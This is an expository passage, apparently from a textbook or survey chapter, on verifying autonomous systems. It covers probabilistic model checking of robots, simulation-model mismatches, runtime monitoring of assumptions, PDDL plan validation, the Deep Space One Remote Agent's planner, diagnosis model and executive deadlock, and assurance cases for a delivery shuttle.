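Simulation can supply the probabilities and times that a model checker's model needs. *Autonomous Agent Behaviour Modelled in PRISM* (Hoffmann, Ireland and colleagues, 2016) studies a drone that searches an arena for objects and carries them to a deposit site. The drone may drop an object on the way, return to base to recharge or have to make an emergency landing. Simulating 10,000 whole missions would have taken over two weeks, so the researchers simulated single actions, such as moving into position above an object, and put the resulting probabilities and times into a PRISM model. Since the model stores times as whole numbers, they rounded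 each time both down and up and left the choice between the two open.

With three objects and a limit of 900 seconds, the model had 116,191,709 states. PRISM built it in about 8 minutes and checked each property in 5 to 14 minutes.

| Outcome of the mission | Lowest probability | Highest probability |
|---|---|---|
| All objects found and delivered | 0.679 | 0.761 |
| Some objects missed | 0.181 | 0.262 |
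| Emergency landing | 0.055 | 0.063 |

The PRISM analysis is faster but less precise. By Hoeffding's bound, 10,000 simulated missions would give the success rate to within 1.4 percentage points with 95 per cent confidence, whereas the PRISM range is 8 points wide. That range also accounts only for rounding. If the small simulations underestimate how much battery an action uses, both ends of the range are wrong. Hoffmann and colleagues had not yet proved that their model matches the simulations. The main advantage of the PRISM analysis is that engineers can change the drone's decision rule and get new results within the hour.

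Some systems are too large even for this. *AS2FM* (Henkel, Lampacrescia and colleagues, 2025) translates a robot's control software, including its messages and timers, and a model of its surroundings into a network of Markov decision processes. It then uses statistical model checking, which simulates random runs of the model until there is enough evidence for a verdict. In a case study with a robot that handles objects, this exposed problems in less than a second, and the time grew in proportion to the size of the model instead of exponentially. Like any random sampling, the method can miss rare failures.

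### A robot that hands over a table leg

Webster, Western and colleagues (2016), in *A Corroborative Approach to Verification and Validation of Human–Robot Teams*, added experiments with a real robot to the loop. BERT 2, a robot with a human-like upper body, picks up a table leg and holds it out to a person. It should let go only when its sensors report that the person is looking at the leg, has a hand on it and is pulling. The researchers set two targets for the share of successful handovers: 95 per cent for a factory and 60 per cent for a laboratory. They arrived at five estimates, in this order:

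| Method | Successful handovers |
|---|---|
| PRISM, assuming that each sensor is right 95% of the time | almost 100% |
| Simulation, 100 runs | 80% |
| Real robot, 10 volunteers, 100 handovers | 88% |
| Simulation after tuning, 500 runs | 87.8% |
| PRISM after revision | 88.0% |

The robot misses the factory target, although it would have met it on the first result alone. Simulation showed that this estimate was too high because the leg sometimes slipped out of the robot's hand, which nobody had thought to model. But the simulator exaggerated the problem. Slipping accounted for the simulated failures but caused only 2 of the 12 failures in the experiments, and sensor errors caused the other ten. Engineers should therefore compare the causes of failure as well as the totals, which look similar here at 80 per cent in simulation and 88 per cent in reality.

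The researchers corrected the simulated weights and forces and adjusted the sensors until each kind of failure was about as common as in the experiments. They also put the measured sensor error rates into the PRISM model, but the result stayed close to 100 per cent. The model let each sensor take many readings during one handover, each with its own chance of error, so a good reading soon followed a bad one. The measured rates, however, were for whole handovers. If a volunteer pulled too gently, for instance, the pressure sensor could miss the pull for the entire attempt. When the researchers limited each sensor to one reading per handover, the result fell to 90.0 per cent, and adding the slipping leg lowered it to 88.2 per cent.

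The last 0.2 points came from a fault that appeared only in simulation. In one of the 500 runs, the robot's control program crashed because it had no code to handle the case where the motion planner did not respond in time. If the crash occurs once in 500 handovers, a set of 100 experiments has an 82 per cent chance of missing it. The missing code is a defect even though the crash may never happen on the real robot, where the computer has a different workload.

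The close agreement at the end is weaker evidence than it looks. The revised PRISM result is simply the product of the measured success rates of the grip and the two unreliable sensors and the simulated rate of runs without a crash:

0.98 × 0.929 × 0.969 × 0.998 ≈ 0.880

The researchers had also tuned the simulator to the same experiments. The three methods now describe the robot's failures consistently, but only new experiments could test whether they predict failures. The 88 per cent is also uncertain. If the 100 handovers were independent, the true rate could plausibly be from 80 to 93 per cent, which is still below the factory target.

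Webster and colleagues name three possible causes of disagreement: a wrong model of the system, a wrong translation of the requirement and an error in a tool. Another of their requirements, that the robot should hand over the leg whenever the person is ready, was translated wrongly. The simulated robot handed over the leg in all 446 cases that the monitor judged, but the real one failed to in 10 of 98. The monitor counted a person as ready when the sensors reported it, so it could not detect a sensor error.

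Each method also left gaps that another filled. The volunteers were always ready, so the experiments never tested whether the robot keeps hold of the leg when a person isn't ready. The simulation tested this 53 times. The simulated person never came within 10 centimetres of the robot, so only the experiments tested the speed limit that applies at that distance. The PRISM model did not include speeds or distances.

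### Searching for mismatches

In these studies, people noticed the disagreements by comparing results. A group at the University of Bremen made a program search for them. Meywerk, Niedzwiecki and colleagues, in *Simulation-Based Debugging of Formal Environment Models*, check plans for a household robot against a logical model of a kitchen. The model divides the kitchen into regions, while the simulator uses exact positions. The search has four steps:

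1. A verification program finds a run of the plan in the logical model that ends in a situation of interest, such as a successful drive across the kitchen.
2. The search picks exact starting positions at random from the regions in which the run begins.
3. The simulator carries out the same actions from there.
4. If the simulation ends in a different situation from the model, the search reports a mismatch. Otherwise it tries new starting positions until it is 99 per cent confident that this run has no mismatch, and then moves on to another run.

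The search found three mismatches, each within 12 simulations and five minutes. First, the simulated robot sometimes dropped an object while driving, which could not happen in the model. Second, an open drawer could block the robot's path, which the model also ignored. This exposed a fault in the plan too, because the robot left a drawer open after finding the spoon inside. Third, the model's regions were too coarse, because the robot could see and reach the spoon from only some positions in a region.

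After the researchers had corrected one plan and the model, the search ran 20 more simulations and found no more mismatches. The 99 per cent figure deserves some caution, though, because in one case the search reached it after only seven simulations. Seven clean runs on their own show, with 99 per cent confidence, only that fewer than 48 per cent of starting positions cause a mismatch. The rest of the confidence comes from assuming that the final positions depend linearly on the starting positions, with normally distributed errors. That assumption may suit a robot driving across a floor, but not a dropped spoon or a blocked path, where a tiny change in position can produce a completely different result.

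A mismatch between the simulator and the model does not show which one is wrong. Meywerk and colleagues expect the simulator to be at fault only rarely. Correcting the model may make it too complicated to check, in which case they suggest that engineers can keep a list of known mismatches and review each proof against it. In *Modelling, Verification and Test of High-Level Robotic Plans*, Meywerk (2023) combines the method with automatic test generation because formal verification becomes too slow for complex plans.

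AI agents have begun to make similar comparisons when they build simulators. *VIVAS* showed how far simulated cars can drift from a symbolic plan, and a simulator can drift from reality in the same way. *Towards Agentic Robots* (2026) describes RoboUniverse-10K, a collection of 10,807 simulated environments for robots. For each one, an AI agent turns a recording of a real demonstration into a simulated scene, a controller and a program that judges success. A second agent compares the simulation with the video, runs the controller again, and checks that the judging program rejects failed attempts and accepts valid solutions that differ from the original. Scenes that fail these checks go back for revision. According to the survey, a scene can look right and stay stable while its friction and contact forces are wrong, so engineers still have to test those directly.

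### Checking the assumptions while the system runs

A model and a simulator can both omit the same thing, which only the real system will then reveal. Most model checking of robots still relies on simulated behaviour, according to *Real-Time Model Checking for Closed-Loop Robot Reactive Planning* (2025). One way to extend the loop to the real system is to monitor a proof's assumptions while the system runs.

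In *Towards a Holistic Approach to Verification and Validation of Autonomous Cognitive Systems*, Ferrando, Dennis and colleagues (2021) write the assumptions about the environment once, in restricted English. Their software turns this text into both the environment model for Agent Java PathFinder and a run-time monitor, so both encode the same assumptions.

Their first example is a cruise-control agent with four inputs: whether it is safe to accelerate, whether the car is at the speed limit, whether the driver is accelerating, and whether the driver is braking. When the inputs could change freely, a check involved 7,378 states and took 12 minutes 7 seconds. The researchers added two assumptions, that the driver accelerates only when it is safe and that the car reaches the speed limit only after the driver has accelerated. This cut the check to 2,947 states and 4 minutes 33 seconds.

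Some drivers violate the assumption about safe driving. To see what such drivers could cause, the researchers changed the agent so that the driver could always override it. The property was roughly that the car keeps returning to a state in which it believes that it is safe or braking. For the changed agent, this was false if the inputs could change freely, but provable under the assumption. In a simulator, a driver who accelerated in unsafe conditions could crash the car, and the monitor reported the broken assumption as soon as the driver accelerated. The monitor took about half a millisecond to process each event, however long the run had lasted.

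For a simulated version of NASA's Curiosity rover, the model checker ran out of memory without the assumptions. With nine of them, it finished in 51 seconds after exploring 10,438 states. One assumption was that a command to open the rover's mast always leads the agent to believe that the mast is open. When the researchers made the mast fail, the monitor reported a violation only once the rover began its next action, because the missing belief might still have arrived before then.

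When an assumption is violated, the proof no longer covers what the system is doing. The system may still be safe, but it needs a planned and timely response. An alarm that sounds as a driver accelerates into danger may be too late. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026) recommends that engineers specify five things for each assumption: the assumption itself, the signal that tests it and how often to read it, the threshold for a violation, the response and its deadline, and who has the authority to confirm or resolve the problem.

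For the shuttle, the assumption to monitor is that it can stop within three seconds. After the half-second reaction, it has 2.5 seconds to brake from 5 metres per second, which requires a deceleration of at least 2 metres per second squared. A monitor can measure the deceleration each time the shuttle brakes. If deceleration falls to 1.5 metres per second squared, the shuttle can lower its top speed to 3.75 metres per second and still stop in three seconds. A slow decline over several weeks would suggest worn brakes long before the shuttle exceeds the three-second limit.

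Monitors can also fail, for example because their readings are outdated, their thresholds are wrong, or they send so many alerts that people stop responding. The brake monitor gets a reading only when the shuttle brakes, so it cannot detect a patch of ice until the shuttle is already trying to stop on it.

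## Checking planners and diagnostic models

In planners and diagnostic systems, the knowledge base is a domain model. It uses symbols to represent facts about one field, such as the actions a shuttle can take or the ways a valve can fail. A general engine uses the model to search for plans or explanations.

The engine, the model and the output each need a separate check. If the model is wrong, a sound engine still produces plans that satisfy it but fail in the world. A faulty engine can produce plans that break the model's rules, even if the model is good. Checking one finished plan does not show whether the next one is correct.

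### Replaying a plan

Most planning research describes domains in PDDL, the Planning Domain Definition Language. Each action has preconditions, which must be true before it is carried out, and effects, the facts it changes. A validator such as VAL goes through a plan in order, checks each action's preconditions and applies its effects. After the last action, it checks whether the goal is true.

Suppose the shuttle stands at a depot with its door open, beside a parcel. The goal is for the shuttle to be at a clinic with the parcel aboard. The domain model has three actions:

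| Action | Preconditions | Effects |
|---|---|---|
| load | shuttle at depot, parcel at depot, door open | parcel aboard |
| close | door open | door closed |
| drive | shuttle at depot, door closed | shuttle at clinic |

A faulty planner proposes close, load, drive. The replay gets as far as the second action:

| Step | Action | Door before the action | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | close | open | allowed; the door is now closed |
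| 2 | load | closed | error: loading needs an open door |

The same three actions pass in the order load, close, drive. The plan "close, drive" fails for a different reason. Both actions are allowed, but the parcel stays at the depot, so the goal is false at the end.

Replaying a plan takes a single pass through it, whereas finding one can take an enormous search. A validator can therefore be much simpler than a planner, which makes it easier to trust. But a validator assumes the domain model is correct. If the modeller forgets to specify that the door must be closed before driving, the validator will also accept "load, drive", and the shuttle will set off with its door open.

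### An oracle for a spacecraft's planner

The planner in Deep Space One's Remote Agent scheduled activities to run in parallel, so its plans had to satisfy constraints on timing as well as order. For example, every idle period of the ion engine had to begin exactly when one period of thrust ended and end exactly when another began.

*Automatic Generation of Test Oracles* (Feather and Smith, 1999) describes a test oracle, a program that decides whether an output is right, for such plans. It loaded a plan's activities into a database and checked each constraint with a query. For the ion engine, one query looked for idle periods that were not immediately followed by thrust. Because there were more than 200 constraints and the planning team kept changing them, Feather and Smith automated the translation of constraints into queries. Checking a typical plan took about two minutes, and they checked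 thousands of plans.

The planning team wanted the oracle to report more than a pass or a fail. All the constraints had the form "for every activity of this kind, there is an activity of that kind", so a plan with no activities of the first kind satisfied the constraint vacuously. The oracle listed these vacuous passes separately so testers could see which constraints a plan had exercised. It also listed constraints that extended beyond the end of the plan and left something for the next plan to satisfy.

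Feather and Smith also tested the oracle itself by planting errors in good plans. Each plan recorded which constraints the planner had considered, and the oracle's findings had to match that record. Genuine faults were rare, so when the oracle reported many faults in one plan, the cause was usually an error in how the oracle interpreted the constraint language.

These queries came from the planner's own constraints, so a plan that passed them showed only that the engine had obeyed its model, not that the model was right. Smith, Feather and Muscettola (2000), in *Challenges and Methods in Testing the Remote Agent Planner*, explain that checking the model requires a second specification. The team wrote a small set of requirements in first-order logic, and spacecraft experts reviewed English versions of them. The modellers had also split some simple rules into several constraints because the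 planner's language could not express them directly. A tester wrote each original rule as a single query to check whether the split version had the intended effect.

A planner can also fail by finding no plan within its time limit. The team tested for both failures with two sets of inputs. One changed a single value at a time from a case known to work, and the other covered every pair of values. They recorded these bugs:

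| Kind of bug | Found by these two sets | Found by interface tests or by chance |
|---|---|---|
| No plan in time | 32 | 1 |
| Incorrect plan | 42 | 9 |
| Interfaces with other software | 28 | 24 |
| Planning engine | 27 | 30 |

Changing one value at a time found 104 of the 129 bugs in the middle column, and covering pairs of values found the other 25. Both sets of tests missed at least one bug because it depended on three values: the engine's start-up time, the time until the next navigation images and the length of a turn.

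A round of 289 tests took almost six weeks of work. Running the tests took only a tenth of a week, but updating the test cases and tools took three weeks, mainly because the planner's inputs and interfaces kept changing. The planner showed no faults in flight, but Smith and colleagues still had no objective measure of its reliability because they knew of no way to measure how much of a planner's domain model a set of tests covered.

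### Searching the domain model

A model checker can examine every plan a domain model permits from a given starting situation. It treats the actions as transitions and looks for a sequence that reaches an unsafe state. To test whether a goal is reachable, the engineer has it try to prove that the goal is *never* true, and any counterexample is a plan. If the proof succeeds, no plan exists, which often means the model is missing something. For instance, the shuttle could never leave the depot if the model lacked the action "close".

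The delivery model has eight states, defined by the shuttle's location, the parcel's location and whether the door is open. The shuttle can reach six of them. It cannot reach the two in which it is at the clinic with its door open, because nothing in the model reopens the door. If the modeller forgets to require a closed door for driving, all eight states become reachable, and the shortest counterexample is a single action, "drive".

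The counterexample reveals a real fault, but an engineer might dismiss it because its path leaves the parcel behind, so no planner would choose it for this goal. The plan "load, drive" achieves the goal with the door open, and a planner that looks for the shortest plan would choose it over the longer, correct plan.

Shrinah and Eder (2018), in *Goal-constrained planning domain model verification of safety properties*, show how to make the checker look for violations that matter to a planner. For a safety property G p and a goal g, they ask the model checker to prove

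¬(F ¬p ∧ F g)

The formula holds if no run both breaks the safety property and reaches the goal. Every action is also blocked once the goal is true, because a planner stops there. The formula would be vacuously true if the goal were unreachable, so reachability is checked first.

Their main example is a diver in a flooded cave who uses up one oxygen tank for each swim and each photograph. The diver must never be away from the entrance without a full tank within reach. The goal is to photograph a certain place and return to the surface. Four versions of the check gave these results:

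| What the check included | Counterexample |
|---|---|
| Safety property only | The diver takes one tank, swims in and is stranded |
| Safety property and the photograph | The diver takes two tanks, swims in, takes the photograph and is stranded |
| Safety property and the whole goal | The diver completes the task, dives again and is stranded |
| The same, with no actions after the goal | None |

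Shrinah and Eder also found a published case of the problem. Another team had used Spin to check that every plan would schedule five activities that produce data. In the counterexample, the only two activities that could empty the buffer came first, when it was still empty, so the buffer filled up after four blocks of data and had no room for a fifth. But scheduling five was the planner's goal, so a sound planner would never have returned that plan. Changing the model to exclude such a path takes work and can introduce new errors.

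With this method, each proof covers only one starting situation and one goal. The second row of the table is a false alarm only if every goal that includes a photograph also includes the diver's return. If users can set their own goals, the planner could produce this plan, in which the diver dies. A system that replans after a fault, as the Remote Agent did, also creates new starting situations, each of which needs its own check.

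Shrinah and Eder say that their method returns only paths that a planner without superfluous actions could choose. That claim seems too strong. Blocking actions after the goal does not remove pointless detours before it, so a run that needlessly passes through an unsafe state before reaching the goal would still count as a violation. This error can cause a false alarm but cannot hide an unsafe plan.

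### Models of faulty equipment

Livingstone, the Remote Agent's diagnostic system, uses a model of how equipment behaves when it is working and when it is broken. A valve, for example, has two normal modes, "open" and "closed", and two failure modes, "stuck open" and "stuck closed". Livingstone tracks the commands sent to the equipment and predicts the sensor readings. If the actual readings differ, it searches for the most likely combination of modes that would explain them.

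*From Livingstone to SMV*, by Pecheur and Simmons, describes a program that translates these models for the model checker SMV. In the translated model, a closed valve has no flow, and a closed valve that receives the command "open" will next be either open or in one of the failure modes. The program also translates the properties to be checked and converts any counterexample back into Livingstone's terms, so the engineers who wrote the model never have to read SMV's language.

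Consistency and completeness turned out to be the most useful properties to check. Together they require that exactly one of the conditions for leaving or staying in a mode be true at each step. If two are true, the model puts the valve in two modes at once, and if none is true, the model doesn't define what happens next. Searching for deadlocks would be pointless because any component may fail spontaneously at any moment, so the model can always make a transition. The translator exposed several minor bugs in the Deep Space One models after extensive conventional testing.

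NASA also used it on a model of a plant for making rocket propellant from the atmosphere of Mars. The model had about 10⁵⁰ states, but SMV, a symbolic model checker, could check it in less than a minute once its variables were in a suitable order. The check was also fast because every state is at most three transitions from the start, so the search needs only a few rounds.

The check leaves out Livingstone's engine. Pecheur and Simmons compare the engine to a compiler, which programmers trust because it is stable and many projects use it. Leaving out the engine also keeps the state space much smaller. Pecheur (2001) reported that the plant model had 7.16 × 10⁵⁵ states, and estimated that an engine that remembers n steps would multiply this by 10^(55n). The compiler comparison suits an old engine better than a new one. The Remote Agent's testers, for example, found 57 bugs in its planning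 engine.

### Can the sensors tell two faults apart?

A model can be free of errors and still give the engine too little information for a diagnosis. Cimatti, Pecheur and Cavada (2003), in *Formal Verification of Diagnosability via Symbolic Model Checking*, use the example of a fuel line with two valves. A small solenoid valve, when open, lets gas push open a larger pneumatic valve. Only the pneumatic valve has position sensors. Suppose both valves are closed and the controller commands the solenoid valve to open:

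| | Run A | Run B |
|---|---|---|
| Fault | Solenoid valve stuck closed | Pneumatic valve stuck closed |
| Command | open | open |
| Sensor reading | pneumatic valve closed | pneumatic valve closed |

Livingstone receives the same commands and readings in both runs, so no method of reasoning could identify the faulty valve from them. A working position sensor on the solenoid valve would distinguish the two runs.

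To search for such pairs automatically, Cimatti and colleagues build a model that contains two copies of the equipment. They force both copies to receive the same commands and give the same readings, but leave their faults free to differ. The model checker then looks for a run that satisfies

F (fault A in copy 1 ∧ fault B in copy 2)

If it finds one, the two halves are a pair like the one in the table. Cimatti and colleagues prove that an ideal diagnostic system could always tell the faults apart if and only if there is none.

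Almost nothing would pass without further conditions. A stuck valve produces no symptoms until someone tries to move it, and with enough broken sensors any reading is possible. Engineers therefore state a context, such as that the controller has opened and closed the valve at least once and that at most one component has failed. They rarely know the right context in advance. Each pair the checker finds shows them either a condition they forgot to state or a real blind spot.

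The researchers applied the method to the main propulsion system of the X-34, an experimental space vehicle, whose Livingstone model had about 800 variables. They doubled the model and removed duplicates, which left about 600 state variables. Model checkers based on decision diagrams had produced no answer after 24 hours, but one based on a SAT solver solved every problem in less than two seconds. They also found a statement missing from the model, which engineers had tested repeatedly.

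A positive result means only that the readings contain enough information, not that Livingstone's engine will find the right diagnosis or that the real valves behave as the model describes. The test also doesn't account for how likely each fault is. If one of two indistinguishable faults is a thousand times more common than the other, guessing the more common one may be good enough in practice.

### The Remote Agent's executive

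The deadlock that stopped the Remote Agent in flight was in a third component, the executive, which carries out plans. The executive is an engine in the sense used here, so the fault was in an engine, not in a plan or a domain model.

The 1997 Spin check covered part of the executive. Havelund, Lowry and colleagues report in *Formal Analysis of the Remote Agent Before and After Flight* that they reduced about 3,000 lines of Lisp to a 500-line model. This took about 12 person-weeks over six calendar weeks, roughly twice the figure Menzies and Pecheur later gave. Each search then took at most 20 seconds. Four of the five errors arose from interactions between processes, and the fifth was a harmless inefficiency in which code ran twice.

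One of the four involved a background process that looked for inconsistencies whenever something changed on the spacecraft. The error needed three events in a particular order:

1. The process checks a counter, sees that nothing has changed and decides to sleep.
2. Before it falls asleep, something changes and the counter goes up.
3. The process goes to sleep anyway and misses the change.

The solution is to make the check and the sleep a single step that nothing can interrupt.

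The Remote Agent took control of Deep Space One on 17 May 1999. By the next morning, it had met 70 per cent of its objectives, but its executive had stopped because two processes were asleep, each waiting for the other to wake it. One had missed its signal through the same three steps. More than 300 hours of system-level tests had never produced the timing needed for this to happen.

The 1997 model did not include the faulty code because developers wrote that code after the check had ended. Havelund and colleagues add that their task had been to evaluate model checking, not to approve the software for flight. The case is therefore weak evidence that the team chose the wrong part to model, but strong evidence that software needs to be checked again after it changes.

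After the failure, the NASA group tried to find the error over a weekend without help from the people who had already diagnosed it. One subgroup read the code, picked out about 700 suspicious lines and located the likely error. Another modelled those lines in Java, and by Sunday morning the model checker had reported the deadlock, confirming that the error could happen. The test was not completely blind, because the group had heard that the failure involved communication between the planner and the executive, and people in both subgroups recognised the pattern from 1997.

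The mission's engineers wrote a patch but decided not to send it. They considered it insufficiently tested, and the deadlock was very unlikely to happen again. The Remote Agent met its remaining objectives in a six-hour run later that week with the fault still in place.

### Plans written by language models

A language model can read a PDDL description and write a plan directly, without a classical planning engine. Engineers cannot verify the model as they would a search algorithm, so they depend more on checking each plan. *Can LLM-Reasoning Models Replace Classical Planning?* (July 2025) compared nine language models with the classical planner Fast Downward and found that even the best of them did not plan robustly. Soon afterwards, *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners* (2025) reported much more favourable results, as its title indicates.

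A validator is useful at either level of skill, because it checks a plan the same way whatever produced it. If half of a model's plans are valid and its attempts are independent, five attempts give a 97 per cent chance of at least one valid plan, which the validator can pick out. In practice, the chance may be lower because a model may make the same mistake every time. Even if every attempt fails, a valid plan may exist, whereas a planner that searches exhaustively can prove that there is none.

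Validators also make scoring fairer. Many problems have several valid plans, so comparing an answer with one stored solution would mark other valid plans wrong. *ProtoReasoning* (2025) accepts any plan that VAL accepts. When the task is to find a plan with the lowest total action cost, it also uses Fast Downward to calculate that minimum. Another task is to put jumbled actions in a valid order without adding or dropping any, which is the repair the shuttle's faulty plan needed.

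Most earlier work used validation to filter or score plans. *On the Generalization Gap in LLM Planning* (2026) instead uses VAL's validation result as a reward during training, and studies whether the benefits carry over to unfamiliar domains. This makes the domain model more important, because the language model learns from any gaps in it. If the delivery model lacked the rule about the door, "load, drive" would earn the same reward as "load, close, drive". Any extra reward for short plans would then teach the language model to plan to drive with the door open.

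## Judging whether the evidence is enough

A reviewer has to decide whether the separate results, taken together, justify letting the shuttle drive. An assurance argument, or safety case, sets out the reasoning. It divides a main claim into smaller claims that together imply it, and gives the evidence for each.

The main claim should be about what happens in the world. *Assurance of Agent Systems* (Winikoff, 2010) uses an example from Daniel Jackson, the designer of Alloy. A safety claim about a radiotherapy machine should concern the dose the patient receives. A claim about only the dose the software computes would not require evidence that the machine delivers that dose.

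For the shuttle, the claim might be that at up to 5 metres per second, it stops before reaching anyone who steps out at least 12 metres ahead and comes no closer. Three smaller claims support this:

1. The sensor reports the person within one second, during which the shuttle covers at most 5 metres.
2. From then on, the rules command "stop" until the shuttle is at rest.
3. The shuttle comes to rest within 6.7 metres of the first "stop" command.

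The total is 11.7 metres. The first 5 metres are easy to overlook because the 6.7-metre figure came from a simulation in which the shuttle detected the person at once. But the model reads its inputs only once per second. If the real program does the same, it can take almost a second to detect someone who steps out just after a reading.

The next table lists the evidence. The rules are the four repaired junction rules plus the rule that once the shuttle begins to brake, it keeps braking until it stops.

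| Property | Model or system | Assumptions | Tool | Cases or scenarios | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exactly one command in every situation | The five rules | A light that is not red is green | Truth table | All 16 combinations of inputs | holds |
| At rest within three steps of a reported person | The rules with four speeds | Each "stop" lowers the speed by one level per second | Model checker | All 32 states | holds |
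| Keeps moving if the way keeps opening | The rules with four speeds | The way is open again and again | Model checker | Every endless run | holds |
| At rest within 6.7 metres of the command | Simulated vehicle | Reaction in 0.5 seconds, braking at 3 metres per second squared | Driving simulator | Full speed; a person who stays, and one who hesitates | holds |
| Reports a person within one second | Real camera and image classifier | – | – | – | no evidence yet |

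The last row is empty, so the argument fails, however good the other rows are. The fourth row also needs more work, because it assumes a braking figure that only tests on the real road can support. How much evidence is enough depends on how much harm a failure would cause, so a shuttle on a fenced industrial site needs less evidence than one outside a school.

### Passes that mislead

All the checks in the table can pass even if the shuttle has a serious fault. Engineers can find out how much a pass is worth by planting errors on purpose and seeing which checks fail. Here are five faulty versions of the rules:

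| Planted error | Check that fails |
|---|---|
| Delete "keep braking until at rest" | At rest within three steps |
| Delete "person ahead: stop" | At rest within three steps |
| Delete "officer waves: go" | none |
| Delete "red: stop" | none |
| Change the default from "go" to "stop" | Keeps moving |

A shuttle that drives through red lights would pass every check, because the list of properties omits the requirement to stop at red unless an officer is waving. Two more properties catch the remaining errors. At a red light with no officer waving, the command must be "stop". If an officer waves while nobody is ahead and the shuttle is not braking, the command must be "go".

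Planted errors can also test the tools. Winikoff cites an experiment in which Gao and colleagues put random faults into a specification. Lurch, a random search tool, found some faults that the model checker Spin missed. A second tool is therefore worth running, but it adds less if it shares parts with the first. For example, if one program translates the rules for both tools, any translation error will affect both checks.

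Some tools also return a certificate, a record that a much simpler program can check. For example, once the engineers had assumed that nobody steps out in front of a moving shuttle, the first shuttle model satisfied P1 (never moving with a person ahead) in all 12 states it could reach. The list of those 12 states is a certificate. A checker only has to confirm that every starting state is on the list, that no transition leads off it, and that P1 is true in each state. An error in the original search then can't produce a false pass, although the model itself could still be wrong.

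Winikoff recommends finding differences between a model and the code through a series of comparisons that each change only one thing. Winikoff's example is a robot that collects rubbish on a grid and takes it to bins. The program ran from 35,840,000 starting situations on a two-by-two grid, which took just under 44 minutes. A separate model of the robot then went through the same kind of systematic search. Because the method of checking was the same, any difference in the results had to come from the model or the program. The full search also provided a benchmark for random testing, which found two of the four kinds of error in 100 runs and all four in 1,000 runs.

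An engineer can run the shuttle's installed program on all 16 combinations of inputs and compare the commands with the truth table. But if the program unintentionally stores information, such as a record of an officer's wave that it never clears, the results may depend on the order of the tests.

An assumption in a proof can become false years after the proof is written. Binary search finds an entry in a sorted list by repeatedly checking the middle of the remaining range. Researchers had proved the standard method correct, and a generation of programmers relied on it. Winikoff recounts how Joshua Bloch then found that the version in Java's library could fail. The code calculated the middle by adding the positions of the two ends of the range and halving the sum. In a very long list, that sum could exceed the largest whole number the program could store. The proof depended on this never happening,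 which was a reasonable assumption when computers had too little memory for such a list. For each assumption, a reviewer should ask how anyone would notice if it stopped being true.

Changes to the rules also invalidate old results. On Deep Space One, the developers wrote the faulty code after the model checking had ended. Repeating the old checks is necessary but may not be enough. Suppose the shuttle's engineers add the rule "ambulance behind: go" just below the braking rule. If they rerun the model checker with the old environment model, which contains no ambulances, the new rule never fires and every property passes. With the ambulance as a fourth input, the model has 64 states, and the check fails when an ambulance is behind the shuttle and a person is ahead. Engineers therefore need to update the environment model along with the rules and record which versions of the two each result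 covers.

### When a learned component supplies the facts

The shuttle's input "person ahead" comes from a neural network that labels camera images. If the network labels a pedestrian with an umbrella as a signpost, the rules correctly output "go" and the shuttle drives at the pedestrian. The proofs about the rules still hold, because they only cover what the shuttle does given its inputs.

Testers need evidence that the network reports people within one second, at 12 metres, in the conditions where the shuttle will drive. An average score over many images does not show this. Suppose the network misses the person in 1 per cent of images and processes ten images per second. If the errors were independent, it would practically never miss someone for a whole second. But if the umbrella causes the errors, the network may make the same mistake in all ten images and could miss nearly one person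 in a hundred. Testers should therefore count encounters with people instead of images, and report the results separately for conditions such as fog and darkness. To support a limit of one missed person in 1,000, they need about 3,000 independent encounters without a miss.

Reviewers also need to know where the training and test images came from. The EU's aviation safety regulator, EASA (2026), suggests in a conference paper that authorities ask how developers selected and labelled their data, whether the data are representative, and how the developers will detect declining performance once the system is in use.

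When something goes wrong, a log of the agent's beliefs helps distinguish a wrong label from a wrong rule. Fisher, Mascardi and colleagues (2020), in *Towards a Framework for Certification of Reliable Autonomous Systems*, point out that certification sometimes has to consider why a system acted as well as what it did. A car may speed because it has a false belief about the limit, or because it believes that speeding is the only way to avoid an accident. In the first case the car needs better perception or a better map, and in the second people have to decide whether the rule is acceptable.

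The rules can limit the damage from wrong labels, though this usually makes the shuttle slower or more hesitant. They can treat "unknown" as a third value and stop the shuttle whenever the network's output is uncertain. They can also use a second sensor and stop the shuttle if either one reports a person. Suppose the two sensors' errors are independent. If each misses 1 per cent of people, both miss only one person in 10,000. But if each gives a false alarm 2 per cent of the time, the shuttle stops needlessly almost 4 per cent of the time. The second sensor also doesn't help when fog blinds both.

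Lowering the speed is more dependable. Suppose the network is reliable in fog only up to 6 metres. At 3 metres per second, the shuttle travels up to 3 metres before the next reading, 1.5 metres while it reacts and 1.5 metres while it brakes, for a total of up to 6 metres. An engineer can prove that the rules enforce this speed limit whenever the shuttle classifies conditions as foggy. That classification also needs evidence, and no rule can help if every sensor gives a wrong reading with high confidence.

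### Winikoff's doubts about proof

Winikoff argued in 2010 that research on verifying agents was too narrow to provide assurance on its own. The rubbish-collecting robot was the main illustration. The robot keeps a map of how much rubbish it believes is in each square, and Winikoff first gives an informal proof that it always finishes its work. The proof uses a measure of the work that remains:

M = h/2 + Σ w(ℓ)

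Here h is the amount of rubbish the robot is holding, and w(ℓ) is the amount it believes is in square ℓ. If the robot has not yet examined square ℓ, w(ℓ) is N + 1, where N is the largest amount in any square. M is zero exactly when the robot holds nothing and believes every square is clean.

Examining a square reduces w from N + 1 to N or less. Picking up t units reduces the sum by t but adds only t/2 for the rubbish in hand, so M falls by t/2. Dropping rubbish in a bin reduces h. Moving leaves M unchanged, but the robot always does something else after a move. M therefore keeps falling until it reaches zero.

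The proof holds only if the map is correct. If the map shows rubbish in an empty square, the robot picks up nothing, so t = 0, M stays the same and the robot repeats the action for ever. If the map shows a dirty square as clean, the robot finishes without collecting the rubbish there. Winikoff saw both errors when running the program. The proof also relies on the unstated assumption that there is at least one bin.

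Writing the right requirement was hard too. "The robot eventually cleans everything" is too strong, because something may block its path. Winikoff therefore tries a requirement that it succeed whenever success is possible:

(I ∧ ∃A [A]G) → [P]G

In words, if the starting conditions I hold and some sequence of actions A is certain to reach the goal G, then the robot's program P must also be certain to reach G. Even this requirement is too strict. If a prize is behind one of two doors and the robot may open only one, opening the right door is certain to win the prize, but the robot can't know which door that is.

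Winikoff's broadest objection is that most failures lie outside the software. Donald MacKenzie analysed about 1,100 computer-related accidental deaths up to 1992. Over 90 per cent involved faulty interaction between people and computers, about 4 per cent involved physical faults, and software errors caused no more than 3 per cent. Winikoff concludes that checking code against a specification could not have prevented the other 97 per cent.

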